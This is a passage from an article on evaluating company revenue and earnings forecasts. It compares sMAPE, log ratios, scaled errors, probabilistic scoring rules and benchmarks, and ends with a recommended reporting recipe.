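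How the scorer combines analysts' forecasts into a consensus also matters. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* tests this on share-price forecasts from I/B/E/S. Methods that always give a consensus below the mean or median generally did better on percentage errors, and those that give one above did better on relative errors (probably errors divided by the forecast, as in section 3). A scorer could make the consensus harder or easier to beat by changing the method, so it is best to choose one before seeing any results.

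### When to ask for probabilities instead

Whatever the error formula, a user sometimes needs a probability more than a point forecast. The drug company will have revenue of 50 or 200, and a forecast of 125 or 100 describes neither case. Probabilities are also more useful when a company may make a loss, or when it will break the terms of its loans if profit falls below a certain level.

*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) separates scoring functions, which judge point forecasts, from scoring rules, which judge probabilities. Its main example of a rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an analyst thinks a drug has a 50% chance of approval. Reporting 50% gives a score of −0.69 whether or not regulators approve the drug. Reporting 70% gives −0.36 if they approve it and −1.20 if they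 don't, for an average of −0.78. Higher scores are better, so the analyst can expect to do better by reporting 50% than 70%.

For revenue at ordinary companies, it is easier to ask for a few quantiles, such as the level that revenue has a 90% chance of staying below. The usual score is the quantile loss. For the 90% level, it equals 0.9 times the amount by which revenue exceeds the forecast level, or 0.1 times the amount by which it falls short. If a forecaster puts the telecom company's 90% level at $53 billion, the loss is 0.1 × $2 billion, or $200 million, when actual revenue is $51 billion, and 0.9 × $1 billion, or $900 million, when it is $54 billion. Dividing the loss by last year's revenue makes companies comparable. A study can report both measures, as *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (2020) does by giving quantile losses at the 50% and 90% levels next to sMAPE.

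Probabilities are harder to check, however. Out of 25 companies, only two or three should exceed their 90% level, so 25 is too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly overconfident one. Tables of point forecasts also don't include probabilities, so anyone making a comparison with analysts would have to ask the analysts for theirs.

### The best case for keeping sMAPE

Makridakis's survey, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, judges all the major measures by two statistical criteria and two that concern users. It concludes that no measure is best and that every choice is a trade-off. The example above supports this conclusion. The survey still prefers sMAPE and the mean squared error for reporting on a single method.

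sMAPE does have practical advantages over its rivals. It needs only the forecast and the actual, while MASE needs years of comparable accounts, price scaling needs a listed share and relative error needs a benchmark. One absurd value can't ruin an average. Most readers understand a percentage, and a scorer can compare the result with decades of published scores.

For revenue, these arguments are fairly strong. sMAPE and the log ratio gave the two forecasters the same scores to one decimal place, and both showed B doing better on the typical company. The log ratio is still the better main score because it treats hedging fairly and keeps large misses visible, but switching between them will rarely change a conclusion about established companies one year ahead. Comparing with past results is less useful than it seems, since section 6 showed that M-competition scores don't carry over to a list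 of companies, but adding a column for sMAPE takes little effort.

The case for sMAPE fails for earnings. The upper limit that protects the average from typing errors also gives B's near miss on the biotech firm a score of 200%, the same as a forecast of $100 per share would get. Readers will take the averages of 48% and 90% as typical errors, but neither is close to any of the eight individual scores.

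### A reporting recipe

The following choices suit a test of forecasts for many companies, one to three years ahead.

| Item | Main score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Average absolute log ratio, with sMAPE beside it | Companies of every size count equally, and the median is the best forecast |
| Net income and EPS | Error divided by market value or share price on the forecast date | Losses and splits cause no trouble, and later price moves can't affect the score |
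| EBITDA, operating income, free cash flow | Error divided by total assets in the last accounts | Lenders have a claim on much of this money too, so the share price is the wrong scale |

Banks need a separate row, or no score for EBITDA and free cash flow, because their assets are so large and these items mean little for them. For every profit item, the scorer should also count how often each forecaster predicted a profit and the company made a loss, or the reverse. Investors care about these cases, and an average error doesn't show them.

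The benchmarks should change with the horizon. One year ahead, the analyst consensus is the hardest benchmark to beat, and a beat rate against individual analysts is also useful if the study reports the number of analysts. The no-change forecast should include any quarters already reported. Two and three years ahead, growth matters more, so revenue forecasts should be compared with both the no-change forecast and one based on the five-year average growth rate. For companies with less than five years of accounts, the no-change forecast has to suffice. Each horizon needs its own column because errors grow with the horizon.

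Every score should come with both a mean and a median, because a few companies can dominate the mean and the median hides them. The share of forecasts that miss by more than some margin, such as 25% for revenue, shows users how often they would have been badly misled. Hewamalage and colleagues trace this idea to a 2019 proposal by Wong. The average signed log ratio shows whether a forecaster tends to forecast too high or too low, which absolute measures cannot show.

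Finally, a study should publish its forecasts and actuals wherever the data licences allow. Hyndman could score M3 again years later because the organisers had published theirs. Publishing the data also lets a reader who disagrees with the choice of measure try another.
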